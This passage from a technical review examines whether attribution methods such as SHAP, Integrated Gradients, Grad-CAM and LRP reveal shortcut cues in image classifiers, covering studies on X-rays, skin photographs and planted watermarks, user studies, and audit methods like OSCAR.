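Adebayo and colleagues (2020) compared 15 attribution methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP, Integrated Gradients and Expected Gradients, on the same planted cue. They pasted pictures of birds onto a sky background and pictures of dogs onto a bamboo forest, and trained a network to tell birds from dogs. When they tested the network on the backgrounds alone, it sorted sky from bamboo with 97% accuracy, so it had learned the cue.

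The team scored the heat maps by comparing them with two versions of the right answer. The strict version gave all the importance to the background and none to the animal. The relaxed version weighted the background by the attributions the method produced for the background alone, because a network might use some parts of a forest more than others. The team used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which measures how alike two images look and equals 1 when they are identical.

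| Method | Similarity to the strict answer | Similarity to the relaxed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| LIME | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| Expected Gradients | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.70 | 0.85 |

On the relaxed version, all 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98, and the team concluded that the maps do identify the false background. Kernel SHAP scored lowest, but its score was the least certain, with a standard error of 0.044 against about 0.012 for the other three methods in the table.

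For comparison, the team reports a similarity of 0.000003 between these maps and random noise, which is an easy standard to beat. A comparison with a sound model's maps of the same pictures would be more demanding and more relevant, because an auditor has to tell a faulty model from a sound one. A background is also an easier target than a hospital tag, because it surrounds the animal and fills much of the picture, while a tag may occupy less than 1% of a film.

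In a study in the same paper, 54 people acted as quality testers for a company selling animal classifiers. They saw pictures of dogs with the model's answers and heat maps, and rated how likely they were to recommend the model from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). With the simplest gradient maps, the median rating was 4 for a sound model and 2 for the model with the false background. With Integrated Gradients, it was 3 for both. Most participants who saw maps of the faulty model said that the maps did not highlight the part of the image they expected, yet some still recommended the model. The team describes the participants as unsure. Participants rejected a model much more firmly when it gave plainly wrong answers for other reasons, but they mostly relied on those wrong answers rather than the maps, and they could not do that with a shortcut model that gives good answers.

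### Tags, lines and occlusions on chest X-rays

Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, applied the test to medical images. They trained networks to detect cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, on CheXpert, a large public set of chest X-rays. They added one of three marks to films of patients with the condition: a hospital tag in the lower left corner, bright vertical lines like those that foreign material in the X-ray machine can cause, or a slanting dark area that blocks the lower part of the film. The mark appeared on 0, 20, 50, 80 or 100% of these positive films and on none of the negative films. The test films had the same mark in the same proportion.

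The AUC rose with the proportion of positive films that carried the mark, and it was almost 1 when all of them did. The test films shared the fault, so the AUC did not reveal it, just as the internal test did not in the example of the two stamped hospitals.

Sun and colleagues measured two things. Confounder sensitivity is the share of the mark's pixels that fall among the 10% of pixels with the highest attributions:

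confounder sensitivity = (pixels of the mark in the top 10%) / (all pixels of the mark)

If a tag covers 400 pixels and 340 of them are in the top 10%, the sensitivity is 0.85. A map of random numbers would score about 0.1. The measure does not penalise a map for highlighting other areas, since the network may use those as well. It does limit the score for large marks. If a mark covers a quarter of the film, even a perfect map can fit only 40% of the mark's pixels into the top 10%, for a score of 0.4.

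The second measure, explanation NCC (normalised cross-correlation), compares the maps of the same film with and without the mark. It is 1 when the two maps have the same pattern and near 0 when they are unrelated. If adding the mark changes the diagnosis, the explanation should change too, so a low value is a good result when the network relies on the mark.

The team compared five post-hoc methods, which explain a network after training, on a standard 50-layer network: LIME, SHAP, Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation and a method that generates altered versions of the film. For SHAP, it used the partition explainer, which hides and restores regions of the image. The team also tested Attri-Net, a network designed to produce an explanation as part of the prediction.

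SHAP was the best of the five. It detected the tag extremely well but the bright lines poorly. Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to the shape of the marks. A tag is compact, so one of SHAP's image regions is likely to cover it completely, whereas a thin line crosses many regions and fills only a little of each. On the lines, only Attri-Net's maps showed the mark in a form a person could easily interpret, and it had the best balance overall. Guided Backpropagation had roughly the same sensitivity whether or not the training films contained the mark, which makes it useless for detecting shortcuts.

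The team recommends SHAP over other post-hoc methods for checking an ordinary network for false cues. That is fair for compact, visible marks, but the test makes detection easier by including only films on which adding the mark changed the diagnosis, at most 100 for each evaluation. Despite its effect on the log odds, the marker swap in the COVID-19 audit would not have qualified, because neither film crossed the usual threshold.

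The selection also complicates the results for networks that never saw the mark in training. Sun and colleagues expect an ideal method to give the mark no importance in these networks. But if adding a tag changed the diagnosis, the tag influenced the network, even if only because it was unfamiliar, and an accurate map should highlight it. At 100%, some results are missing because no film met the selection condition.

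### Hand and knee X-rays

Adebayo and colleagues (2022) asked what happens when the person looking at the explanations does not know what the false cue is. Their example is an engineer who receives a network for detecting knee arthritis and does not know that it relies on a hospital tag. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade the severity of arthritis from knee X-rays, and identify dog breeds. The planted cue was a tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. On the hand X-rays, for example, the letters "MGH" marked children who had not reached puberty.

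To test whether a network had learned the cue, they took images that it did not assign to the marked group, added the cue, and measured the share it now assigned to that group. They called a network "spurious" if the share was above 0.85 and "normal" if it was below 0.1 for every cue and group. They then had four kinds of heat map, from spurious and normal networks on images with and without the cue. Their three main measures compare these maps using SSIM. They treated SSIM values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, and above 0.75 as high.

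The table gives the scores for Integrated Gradients, the closest relative of Expected Gradients that they tested.

| Measure | Maps compared | Good result | Hand, tag | Knee, tag | Hand, blur | Knee, blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known Spurious Signal Detection | Spurious network on images with the cue, against an ideal map showing only the cue | High | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Cause-for-Concern | Both networks on images without the cue | Low | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
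| False Alarm | Both networks on images with the cue | Low | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.33 |

In the first row, Integrated Gradients found the tag on the hand films moderately well but did not find the blur. The second row is harder to interpret. A high value would mean that the spurious network's maps look like a normal network's when the cue is absent, so they would give the engineer no reason for suspicion. The actual value, 0.35, is weak similarity on the team's own scale, which seems to mean that the maps could alert the engineer. Yet the paper concludes that the methods do not reveal the tag to someone who does not know about it.

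One argument for this conclusion is that the false alarm scores are typically higher than the cause-for-concern scores, for example 0.53 compared with 0.35. Adebayo and colleagues infer that the methods are more likely to raise a false alarm than to warn of a faulty network. This does not follow from their definitions, because a low cause-for-concern score means that the two networks' maps differ, and a warning requires such a difference. Reversing the score so that a high value means a visible difference turns 0.35 into 0.65, which is higher than 0.53.

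An appendix to the longer version of the paper contains a better argument, based on how people use these methods. An engineer looks at the maps of one network, one image at a time. To detect the tag, she must either examine an image that has it and notice that the map highlights it, or examine images without it and notice that something is wrong with their maps. She must also ask for the explanation of the right output, which here is the age group that the tag predicts. The cause-for-concern score compares the network with a sound twin. The engineer has no such twin, so she can't see that the maps differ, and they warn her only if they look wrong on their own.

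Even a sound twin might not help much, because two sound networks that start training from different random weights can also produce different maps. Part of the difference behind the 0.35 may therefore have nothing to do with the tag. The published tables don't include a score comparing two sound networks, which would have settled this.

The scale of these measures is also open to question. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, tested the three measures on artificial heat maps for simple drawings of hearts and ovals. Ideal maps, which always highlighted exactly what they should, scored 1.000 for detecting the known cue, while maps of random noise scored 0.965. On the other two measures, the ideal and random maps scored within 0.006 of each other. An SSIM of 0.35 on X-rays evidently can't be compared directly with one of 0.99 on drawings, and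 a value has little meaning until someone has computed what a useless method would score on the same images.

Other results make the paper's negative conclusion sounder than it would be on the 0.35 alone. Even when the team knew where to look, Integrated Gradients scored below 0.2 for the blur on both sets of X-rays. False alarms were also a serious problem. A further measure compared a normal network's maps of tagged images with the ideal map, which shows only the tag. For hands, the normal network scored 0.46 and the spurious one 0.67, a useful difference. For knees, the scores were 0.41 and 0.47, and for dogs, 0.77 and 0.79, so a highlighted tag on a dog photograph was almost no evidence that the network relied on tags.

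The team also ran a study with 200 people, who rated a dog breed classifier on the same scale from 1 to 5. About half had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers told only one of two groups which false cues might be present. Some participants saw one of three kinds of explanation, and a control group saw only the classifier's answers. The first kind was a heat map from SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over many noisy copies of the image. The second came from TCAV, which tests whether a network's output depends on a concept the user has specified, such as a tag. The third listed the training images that most influenced the answer.

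| Explanation | Sound model, not told | Sound model, told | Faulty model, not told | Faulty model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None (control) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The figures are median ratings. Among people who did not know about the cue, no kind of explanation led them to reject the faulty model. Among those who did know, only TCAV led to rejection, with a median of 2. People who did not know about the cue gave the faulty model a 4 without any explanation and a 3 with SmoothGrad, a difference the team marks as statistically significant. The SmoothGrad maps moved people from approval to indecision, which might be enough to prompt further checks in a hospital but would not stop a purchase on its own. The study did not include SHAP or any medical images, and only 51 of the 200 participants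 described themselves as machine learning researchers or practitioners.

### When a sound model's map highlights the mark

The false alarms matter for any audit that starts from a highlighted marker, and newer evidence suggests they are common. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 4,800 photographs of each. In one version of the data, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In a second, it appeared on half of each, so it carried no information about the animal. A third had no watermarks.

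The first group of networks learned the shortcut. Their average AUC was 0.923 on photographs with the same pattern of watermarks and 0.790 on photographs where the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. The networks trained on the balanced version had AUCs of 0.887, 0.886 and 0.892 on the three kinds of test data, so the watermark barely affected their performance.

Clark and colleagues then computed maps with five methods, including Integrated Gradients and Gradient SHAP, which is close to Expected Gradients. For each map, they divided the average importance inside the watermark's area by the average over the whole image. This ratio was usually about 1 for photographs without a watermark. For photographs with one, it was much higher in all three groups of networks, including those trained without watermarks. The presence of a watermark in the test photograph explained more than 45%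 of the variation in the ratio, while whether the watermark had predicted the animal in training explained at most 3%. A simple edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all, produced similar pictures.

The cause is probably that Integrated Gradients and related methods multiply the gradient by the difference between the image and the reference, which is large for a bright, sharp-edged mark. A trained network's output usually depends at least slightly on every pixel, and a small gradient times a large difference can still stand out. Clark and colleagues also found that the watermark had much less importance in the maps when they encoded bright areas as small numbers, as expected if the multiplication was responsible.

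Some of the highlighting is legitimate, however. Networks trained without watermarks did slightly worse on photographs that had them (an AUC of 0.871 on the balanced test data, against 0.898 without watermarks), so the mark affected their output. A network trained on the balanced version may also need to detect the watermark in order to discount it and use the fur underneath. Clark and colleagues call such an input a suppressor. Attributing importance to the watermark would then describe the network correctly, but it would not reveal a shortcut.

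They also took absolute values, which discards the direction of each score. The watermark's scores should push consistently towards "dog" if the network uses it as a sign of "dog", but need not if the network merely discounts it. An auditor might be able to tell the two apart by adding up the signed scores within the mark, but this experiment did not test that.

These results weaken the evidence from the heat maps in the COVID-19 audit. Many of the maps highlighted laterality markers, but such maps tend to highlight sharp white letters on a dark film. The main reason for more confidence in the maps is the second marker swap, where replacing markers that the maps had not highlighted had almost no effect on the model's output.

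### Known and unknown shortcuts

Sun and colleagues recommend SHAP for finding false cues, while the 2022 study doubts that such explanations can find cues nobody has thought of, but the two studies disagree less than this suggests. Guided Backpropagation is the only method both tested, and both found that it highlights the cue whether or not the network relies on it. Sun and colleagues did not test Integrated or Expected Gradients, so their poor results for gradient-based methods do not apply directly to the method used in the COVID-19 audit. The 2022 study did not test SHAP or LIME. Both studies found that explanations can reveal a compact, visible tag on images that contain it, but work less well for cues without a compact shape, such as the lines in one study and the blur in the other.

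The difference between hiding regions and following gradients explains some of the rest. If SHAP hides a tag that the network ignores, the output barely changes and the tag gets a score near zero, provided that the covering patch does not itself disturb the network. Small, inconsistent effects of single pixels tend to cancel out over the region. Gradient-based maps show those effects pixel by pixel, so they can trace a thin line but are more likely to raise false alarms. An auditor would probably do better with SHAP for a tag and with a pixel-level method for a line, but choosing this way requires an idea of what the cue looks like.

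The studies also looked at different images. Sun and colleagues scored only films on which the mark changed the diagnosis, and they had to know the mark to make the version without it. The pessimistic part of the 2022 study concerns images that lack the cue, but the absence of a mark can also be informative. Suppose a network gives log odds of 4 to a film with a tag and −4 to a film without one. If half of the background films have the tag, the average output is 0, and the empty corner of an untagged film gets a score of −4. An auditor would see the empty corner highlighted, which is odd enough to investigate. The 2022 study used the darkest possible values as its reference for Integrated Gradients. A black pixel scores zero under that reference, so the study's maps could not show this effect in an empty black corner. In the watermark experiment, where the methods ran with their default settings,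 the spot where the watermark would have been usually got no more importance than the rest of the photograph.

Adebayo and colleagues attribute the difference between their two studies to what the auditor knew beforehand. In 2020 they knew that the background was the false cue and confirmed that the maps highlighted it. In 2022 they asked whether someone without that knowledge would have noticed the cue. They suggest that many earlier successes with explanations, their own and others', involved a cue that the researchers already suspected. On this view, heat maps are better at confirming a suspicion than at raising one. The shoulders in the COVID-19 films are a counterexample, but the conditions made them easier to notice. They were visible on the films that the team examined, and the people looking at the maps were medical students who knew where COVID-19 should appear.

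Cardozo and colleagues replied to the 2022 study with a test that used no human viewers. For each planted cue (a small square, a stripe or noise over the whole image), they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not, using pictures of simple shapes. They then trained another program on explanations from 70 networks of each kind to tell which kind had produced an explanation, and tested it on the remaining 30 of each. Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%. With Integrated Gradients maps, the program was 72 to 83% accurate on flat shapes and 99 to 100% accurate on three-dimensional ones. For images that neither contained the cue nor belonged to the group it marked, accuracy was still at least 98% on three-dimensional shapes but only 59 to 69% on flat ones.

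The maps thus contain traces of a shortcut that are invisible to people, even when the image lacks the cue. Cardozo and colleagues see this as a reason to develop tools that can detect those traces. But their program had learned from 70 networks with the same fault it was looking for, so the shortcut was already known, although nobody had to point it out on the image. To use this approach on the COVID-19 classifiers, the Washington team would have had to train dozens of networks to rely on shoulder position before anyone suspected that it was a shortcut.

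## From heat maps to a finding: who looks, and at how many images

Cardozo and colleagues used a program to read the heat maps of 200 networks, but an auditor usually has one network and reads its maps by eye. To conclude from a heat map that the network uses a shortcut, she has to notice a highlighted region, decide that it is unrelated to the disease, and decide that the network relies on it often enough to matter, and she can make a mistake at each step.

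### What a viewer can miss

Some cues are spread across the whole image, so they don't make any region of the heat map stand out. Suppose a chest X-ray model adds 4 to the log odds because the film's overall exposure is typical of one hospital, and 2 because of an opacity in the lung. On a map of 50 patches, the exposure adds 0.08 to each patch, and the patch with the opacity gets 2.08, 26 times as much as any other. The viewer sees a bright spot in the lung on a faint haze, although the exposure contributed twice as much as the opacity. If 30 of the patches lie outside the lungs, their scores add up to 2.4 of the 6 points. That total would look suspicious, but viewers judge the map by its colours and don't add up the scores.

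A cue can also overlap the organ that doctors examine. If a heart failure model uses sex as a shortcut, its map may highlight the heart and appear medically sound. Young, Booth and colleagues (2019) warn of a similar problem with skin photographs in *Deep neural network or dermatologist?*. Dermatologists check the border of a mole for signs of melanoma, and many saliency methods trace edges regardless of what the network has learned, so a bright outline can be mistaken for medical reasoning. Closer inspection of the map does not help, so the auditor needs another test, such as scoring the model separately on men and women.

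A few images can mislead in either direction. If a model relies on a cue in 5% of films, an auditor who looks at ten random films has a 60% chance of missing it, and she would need 59 films for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the maps highlight a harmless marker in 2% of films, a test set of 1,000 contains 20 striking examples, enough to fill a figure in a paper. The Washington team partly guarded against this by sorting 100 random films from each data set by hand, but a cue that matters in 3% of films would still be absent from a random hundred about one time in 20.

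### Thirty melanoma models

Young and colleagues ran into all these difficulties when they tried Kernel SHAP on a medical task in 2019. They used HAM10000, a public collection of magnified skin photographs, to train networks to tell melanomas from naevi (ordinary moles). Because there were 5,403 naevi and only 614 melanomas, they added altered copies of the melanomas and drew 15 random subsets of the training data. They trained 30 networks with different settings, all starting from a network built for ordinary photographs. On 200 held-out images of each kind, the average AUC was 0.85, similar to that of published models, and it varied little between networks. They cite an AUC of about 0.79 for dermatologists.

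They explained a random selection of the networks with Kernel SHAP and Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM takes the patterns that a network's last convolutional layer detects, weights each by its influence on the predicted class, and adds them up into a coarse map. Before interpreting the maps, they made three checks. First, they ran each method twice on the same network and image. The Grad-CAM maps were identical, but the Kernel SHAP maps had an average SSIM of 0.92 because Kernel SHAP samples the combinations it tests. Second, they scrambled the weights of a network's layers, which changed both kinds of map, so the maps depended on the network. Third, they compared maps of the same images from three networks with the same AUC of 0.85. The maps differed, with an average variation in SSIM of 20% for both methods.

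This comparison supports a weaker conclusion than Young and colleagues' claim that models with the same AUC can use "completely different rationales". For Kernel SHAP, up to 8 of the 20 points could be sampling noise, since two runs on the same network differed by that much. Grad-CAM has no sampling noise, so its 20% reflects real differences between the networks, but two networks that both rely only on the mole could still differ in which parts of it they use.

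The most suggestive result came from a photograph of a melanoma with dark corners, which a round lens leaves in a rectangular image. One network classified it correctly with a confidence of 0.999, while another called it a naevus with a confidence of 0.996. Both methods highlighted the corners for the network that was wrong, and the team concluded that it had learned to use them. This is probably right, since two such different methods agreed. But the team did not paint over the corners and run the network again, which would have shown in seconds whether it was using them on that image.

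The team also did not count how often this happened. They reported that "several" images suggested a shortcut, so we can't tell whether two of the 30 networks relied on the corners or 20 did. Most of the maps did not clearly show anything clinically meaningful at the resolution they used, and on one naevus the Grad-CAM map covered nearly the whole lesion. The team noted that inspecting maps by eye would probably be impractical for a large test set. They instead proposed showing the map with each prediction, so that a doctor could ignore a prediction whose map highlighted an irrelevant region. They added that a map highlighting the mole would not mean that the model's reasoning was sound.

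### Clinicians and a biased model

Leaving the check to the doctor only works if doctors notice when a map is wrong. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this in a randomised study with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. According to The Hospitalist, 226 of them saw a model's predictions with explanations, and 231 saw the predictions alone. Each participant read short case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or COPD was the cause. Two baseline cases had no AI input, and six came with a prediction. Some predictions came from a standard model and others from a systematically biased one.

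Diagnostic accuracy rose by 4.4% over the baseline with the standard model's predictions and explanations, but fell by 11.3% with the biased model's predictions. Jabbour and colleagues report that explanations did not mitigate this harm.

The study's key points describe the explanations as "image-based" and do not mention SHAP, so the result applies to SHAP only by analogy. The analogy is fairly close, because a SHAP map of an X-ray also relies on the reader to recognise that a highlighted region is irrelevant, though a different kind of map might be easier to read. Unlike auditors, the participants were diagnosing patients, not looking for faults in a model, and with at most six predictions each, they could not have judged whether an odd highlight recurred. The result fits the 200-person study by Adebayo and colleagues, in which no explanation led people who had not been told about the false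 cue to reject the faulty model.

Explanations may not help specialists much even when nobody has tampered with the model. A 2026 review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain MRI scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a SmoothGrad map. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant. The review classed only eight studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of these, 118 people rated counterfactual images above LIME and LRP (layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a network's output back through its layers and gives each unit a share). Counterfactual images show how a picture would have to change for the model to change its answer, and they resemble the Washington team's converted X-rays. But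 the participants were not experts, and the ratings covered understanding, trust and satisfaction, although higher trust is no benefit if the model is faulty.

### Ranking regions over a whole data set

Averaging SHAP scores over all patients works for patient records because each column means the same thing for everyone. In images, the same pixel position may show a rib in one patient and a shoulder in another, so researchers who summarise heat maps first have to decide what to compare.

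OSCAR (Ordinal Scoring Correlations for Attribution Representations), which Achara and colleagues published in December 2025, compares regions. The auditor supplies a set of test images and three networks. One is the network under audit. Another, the baseline, learns the same diagnosis from training data in which a suspect trait, such as sex, is balanced between sick and healthy patients. The last learns to recognise the trait itself. OSCAR then works as follows:

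1. It computes a heat map for every test image and every network.
2. It divides each map into the same regions, averages the importance within each region, and ranks the regions from most to least important.
3. It takes each region's median rank over all the images, which gives one ranking per network.
4. It measures how far the audited network's ranking agrees with the trait network's ranking beyond what the baseline explains.

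The last step uses a partial correlation. If r stands for an ordinary correlation between two rankings, and A, T and B for the audited, trait and baseline networks, it equals

ρ = (r_AT − r_AB × r_TB) / √[(1 − r_AB²)(1 − r_TB²)]

Suppose the audited network's ranking has a correlation of 0.8 with the sex network's and 0.6 with the baseline's, and the sex network's and baseline's rankings have a correlation of 0.5. Then ρ is 0.72, so the audited network relies on similar regions to the sex network even after accounting for the baseline. If the audited network's correlations were instead 0.5 with the sex network and 0.9 with the baseline, ρ would be only 0.13. The audited and sex networks might then both rely on the lower chest simply because fluid collects there. This method at least partly addresses the problem of overlap, because it compares the audited network with one known to detect sex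 instead of asking whether a region looks medically sensible.

Achara and colleagues tested OSCAR on pleural effusion in CheXpert films. In their training set, 4,975 of the 5,000 films with effusion came from women and 4,975 of the 5,000 without it came from men. The partial correlation was between 0.90 and 0.92 for a 50-layer ResNet and between 0.76 and 0.80 for another architecture, depending on how they divided the films. The correlation fell towards zero as they made the training data more balanced. It was also high, at 0.89, for a network trained on data skewed by sex to detect Alzheimer's disease from brain scans.

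The regions that contributed most on the chest films were spread widely over the image. The team suggests that the shadow of breast tissue may be partly responsible but warns that the networks may not follow such human explanations. OSCAR thus detected reliance on a cue that someone looking at individual maps would have struggled to see. Its p-values are probably too small, though, because they come from shuffling the regions as if they were independent. Neighbouring regions in fact have nearly the same values, because a Grad-CAM map starts as a coarse grid that the program stretches over the film.

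A simpler check also exposed the fault. On a test set with equal numbers of men and women, with and without effusion, the ResNet's accuracy in its worst group was about 26%, far below chance. Testing whether the network's internal features contained information about sex would have been misleading, because a simple classifier could predict sex from them almost as well for the balanced network (AUC 0.909) as for the skewed one (0.924). OSCAR adds the shortcut's location to the accuracy figures, but this helps little when the cue is diffuse. When the team used the map to turn down the shortcut regions inside the ResNet, accuracy in the worst group rose only from about 26% to 30%, and in the other architecture it fell slightly.

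OSCAR also requires the auditor to name the trait, because she must have labels for it and train a network to detect it. The data must also allow a balanced baseline. The first Washington data set would not have allowed one balanced by source, because almost none of its negative films came from the same source as the positives.

The maps in these experiments came from Grad-CAM, LRP and a version of LRP for transformers (a newer type of network), none of which is a Shapley method. OSCAR accepts any heat map, so it could use SHAP scores for image regions. But it keeps only the order of the regions, so it would discard their additivity.

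### Grouping images that share a shortcut

The median hides cues that matter only in some images. If a region ranks near the top in 30% of films and near the bottom in the rest, its median rank is near the bottom, so OSCAR's summary will not show it. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) therefore keep the images separate in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*.

The method, published in August 2026, starts from the same three networks and computes the partial correlation for each image. It then splits this correlation into contributions from each region, giving a "shortcut map". A similar calculation, with the baseline and the trait network swapped, gives a "task map" of the regions the audited network shares with the baseline. A clustering program sorts the pairs of maps into groups, eight in the main experiments. The auditor sees each group's average shortcut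 map, average task map, typical images, and error rate.

The team applied this to three medical data sets, again with a correlation built into the training data. Effusion was correlated with sex in CheXpert (chest films), tumours with hospital in Camelyon17 (tissue images), and melanoma with image source in ISIC2019 (skin photographs). The maps were easiest to read on the chest films, where shortcut maps centred on the breast shadow or on areas below the lungs, and task maps centred on the lungs. On the tissue images both maps were generally diffuse, and on the skin photographs some shortcut regions lay close to the lesion or overlapped it.

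To test whether the maps identified regions that mattered, the team covered an eighth of each image and measured the largest gap in accuracy between any two groups of patients. A shortcut makes this gap large, so covering the shortcut should reduce the gap. The table gives the gap in percentage points, using the average maps for each image's group.

| Data and network | Nothing covered | Shortcut regions covered | Task regions covered | Random regions covered |
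|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest films, ResNet | 41.4 | 35.5 | 46.8 | 35.7 |
| Chest films, transformer | 36.9 | 29.6 | 58.3 | 60.1 |
| Tissue, ResNet | 39.8 | 49.5 | 54.4 | 41.7 |
| Tissue, transformer | 31.6 | 39.5 | 43.4 | 35.9 |
| Skin, ResNet | 25.0 | 27.2 | 31.7 | 40.2 |
| Skin, transformer | 38.2 | 34.5 | 34.2 | 36.7 |

As hoped, for the transformer on chest films, covering the shortcut regions narrowed the gap and covering random regions widened it a great deal. For the ResNet on the same films, covering random regions worked just as well as covering the supposed shortcut. On tissue images, covering the shortcut regions gave worse results than covering random ones. Achara and colleagues point out that a hospital's identity can show in the staining and the scanner's colours, which are spread across the whole image, so no mask can isolate them.

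The team picked two of the eight groups to show in the paper's figures because their ten most typical images had the highest error rates. Images selected this way will look alarming for almost any model. A fairer test used half of the test images to find the groups and their error rates, and the other half to check them. The fifth of the images that the method ranked as riskiest contained well over a fifth of the errors. That makes the method useful for deciding which images a person should inspect first, but it doesn't show that a shortcut caused the errors, since some groups may contain difficult films.

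A shortcut map can also mark a region that both networks ignore more than the baseline predicts, because the calculation counts agreement in either direction. This work used maps from LRP and its transformer version, with further tests on Grad-CAM and two methods designed for transformers, so it does not test Shapley values either.

### Searching for a cue that nobody has named

Both of these methods test a suspicion about a known trait. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) describe a search that can begin without any such suspicion. The idea is that a network that uses a false cue in some images will process them differently from the rest, so the unusual cases should stand out.

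In the main example, the program takes the melanoma images from ISIC2019 and a ResNet trained to recognise melanoma. For each image, it uses LRP to score the pixels and the model's internal channels (units that each respond to one kind of pattern). It then compares the scores for every pair of images and draws a chart that places images with similar scores close together. People look at the clusters that lie apart from the rest and decide what the images in each one have in common. The program can also compare the channels to find ones that behave unlike the others.

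Clustering by pixel scores grouped the images with a black circle around the lesion, which comes from the microscope and always appears in the same place. It did not group the images with rulers, because a ruler can be anywhere in the picture. Clustering by channel scores did group them, and comparing the channels also revealed white hair and a bluish tint.

The team had brightened some of the chest films of patients with enlarged hearts. A single map cannot show such a diffuse cue as a region. The team found it easily by clustering the images, but it was hard to see when they compared channels. A summary over many images can therefore reveal a cue that has no location, provided that the brightened films produce similar scores.

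The team had pasted the black circles into some melanoma images, and researchers already knew that ISIC2019 contained rulers. The experiments show that the search can bring such cues to a person's attention, but a data set with undocumented faults would be a harder test.

The search can also miss the strongest shortcuts. A planted timestamp on images of the digestive tract and planted noise in heart recordings did not always stand out as unusual, presumably because the network relied on them so often that they looked normal. Pahde and colleagues suggest examining the network's typical ways of reaching a prediction as well. Conversely, an unusual cluster may reflect a rare but valid sign of disease, so the team wants medical experts to judge the clusters.

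Once someone has recognised a cue in a few images, the program helps find the others. It computes a direction in the network's internal activations that separates the known examples from images without the cue, then ranks the whole data set by how far each image lies in that direction. People check the top of the list, correct the labels, and repeat. The highest-ranked images that nobody had labelled as containing a ruler or a pacemaker did contain one. This gives an auditor a count of affected images, which Young and colleagues lacked for dark corners.

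The scores in this search came from LRP. Superpixel SHAP doesn't score a network's internal channels, so it could replace LRP only in the version of the search that uses pixel scores, and that version missed the rulers. Related gradient-based methods such as Expected Gradients could in principle score the channels as well.

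## What ablation, external tests and data audits found, and what attribution added

Researchers found several well-known shortcuts in medical imaging without Shapley-based explanations, by hiding parts of the images, testing models at other hospitals, or examining where the data came from. They found some of these shortcuts before the University of Washington team posted its COVID-19 audit in September 2020. Attribution therefore deserves credit only for what it adds to these checks.

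### Hospital identity in pneumonia models

In July 2018, 26 months before the Washington preprint, Zech and colleagues first posted *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*. They tested whether pneumonia networks trained at one hospital would work at another. In three of five comparisons the external AUC was significantly lower than the internal one, but networks trained only at Mount Sinai or only at NIH showed no significant loss in Indiana, where positive films were scarce.

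Splitting the test films by hospital was more informative than the external test. A network trained only on Mount Sinai films had an AUC of 0.802 at Mount Sinai and 0.717 at NIH, but 0.862 on the two test sets combined. The network presumably gave Mount Sinai films higher outputs on the whole, and more than nine in ten of the pneumonia films came from Mount Sinai, so pooling the hospitals raised the AUC. A developer needs only the name of the hospital for each film to run this check.

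The cohorts with adjusted disease rates then confirmed the cause. The effect also appeared in the opposite direction, when nearly all the pneumonia cases came from NIH instead of Mount Sinai, with an internal AUC of 0.849 and an Indiana AUC of 0.683. The team kept the pneumonia rate equal between men and women in these cohorts, which rules out sex as the explanation.

Zech and colleagues used heat maps on a separate network that recognised hospitals. They planned the analysis of hospital recognition after they had trained the pneumonia networks and compared them across hospitals. The maps were activation maps, which do not involve Shapley values. The network's last convolutional layer divides a film into 49 squares, and the team calculated how strongly each square alone indicated each hospital. Even in the least revealing of 100 NIH films, the network could identify NIH with at least 95%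 certainty from any one of 21 squares. Because so much of each film indicated the right hospital, the metal token stood out only after the team subtracted the scores for the other two hospitals and then the film's average.

The team relied on the cohorts to work out what the pneumonia networks used, and described heat maps as an inexact way to find out what drives a prediction.

### COVID-19 films with the lungs blacked out

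In *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, Maguolo and Nanni (2020) asked whether a network could tell COVID-19 data sets apart without seeing the lungs. They first posted the paper in April 2020, five months before the Washington preprint, and revised it later. When they ran the experiments, the Spanish collection that supplied the positives in the Washington team's Dataset II was not yet available.

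They used four collections: the 144 COVID-19 films then in the repository that later supplied the positives in the Washington team's Dataset I, the NIH films, CheXpert, and 5,863 children's X-rays from Kaggle. They shrank each film until its shorter side measured 360 pixels, painted a black square over the middle, and trained AlexNet to identify which collection the film came from. On a square film, a 300-by-300-pixel patch covers 69% of the area, including most of the lungs.

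The table gives the AUC for distinguishing the COVID-19 collection from each of the others. If the uncovered part of the film contained no information about its source, every value would be about 0.5.

| Side of the black square | Against NIH | Against CheXpert | Against Kaggle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 pixels | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.993 |
| 270 pixels | 0.921 | 0.965 | 0.990 |
| 240 pixels, with contrast evened out and films cropped | 0.921 | 0.957 | 0.974 |

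The last row shows the result of trying to remove two obvious clues: the strong contrast of CheXpert films, and a film's proportions, which might reveal its source. The attempt made little difference. However, the network was better at ranking films than at labelling them. With the largest square, it named the right collection for only 88 of the 144 COVID-19 films.

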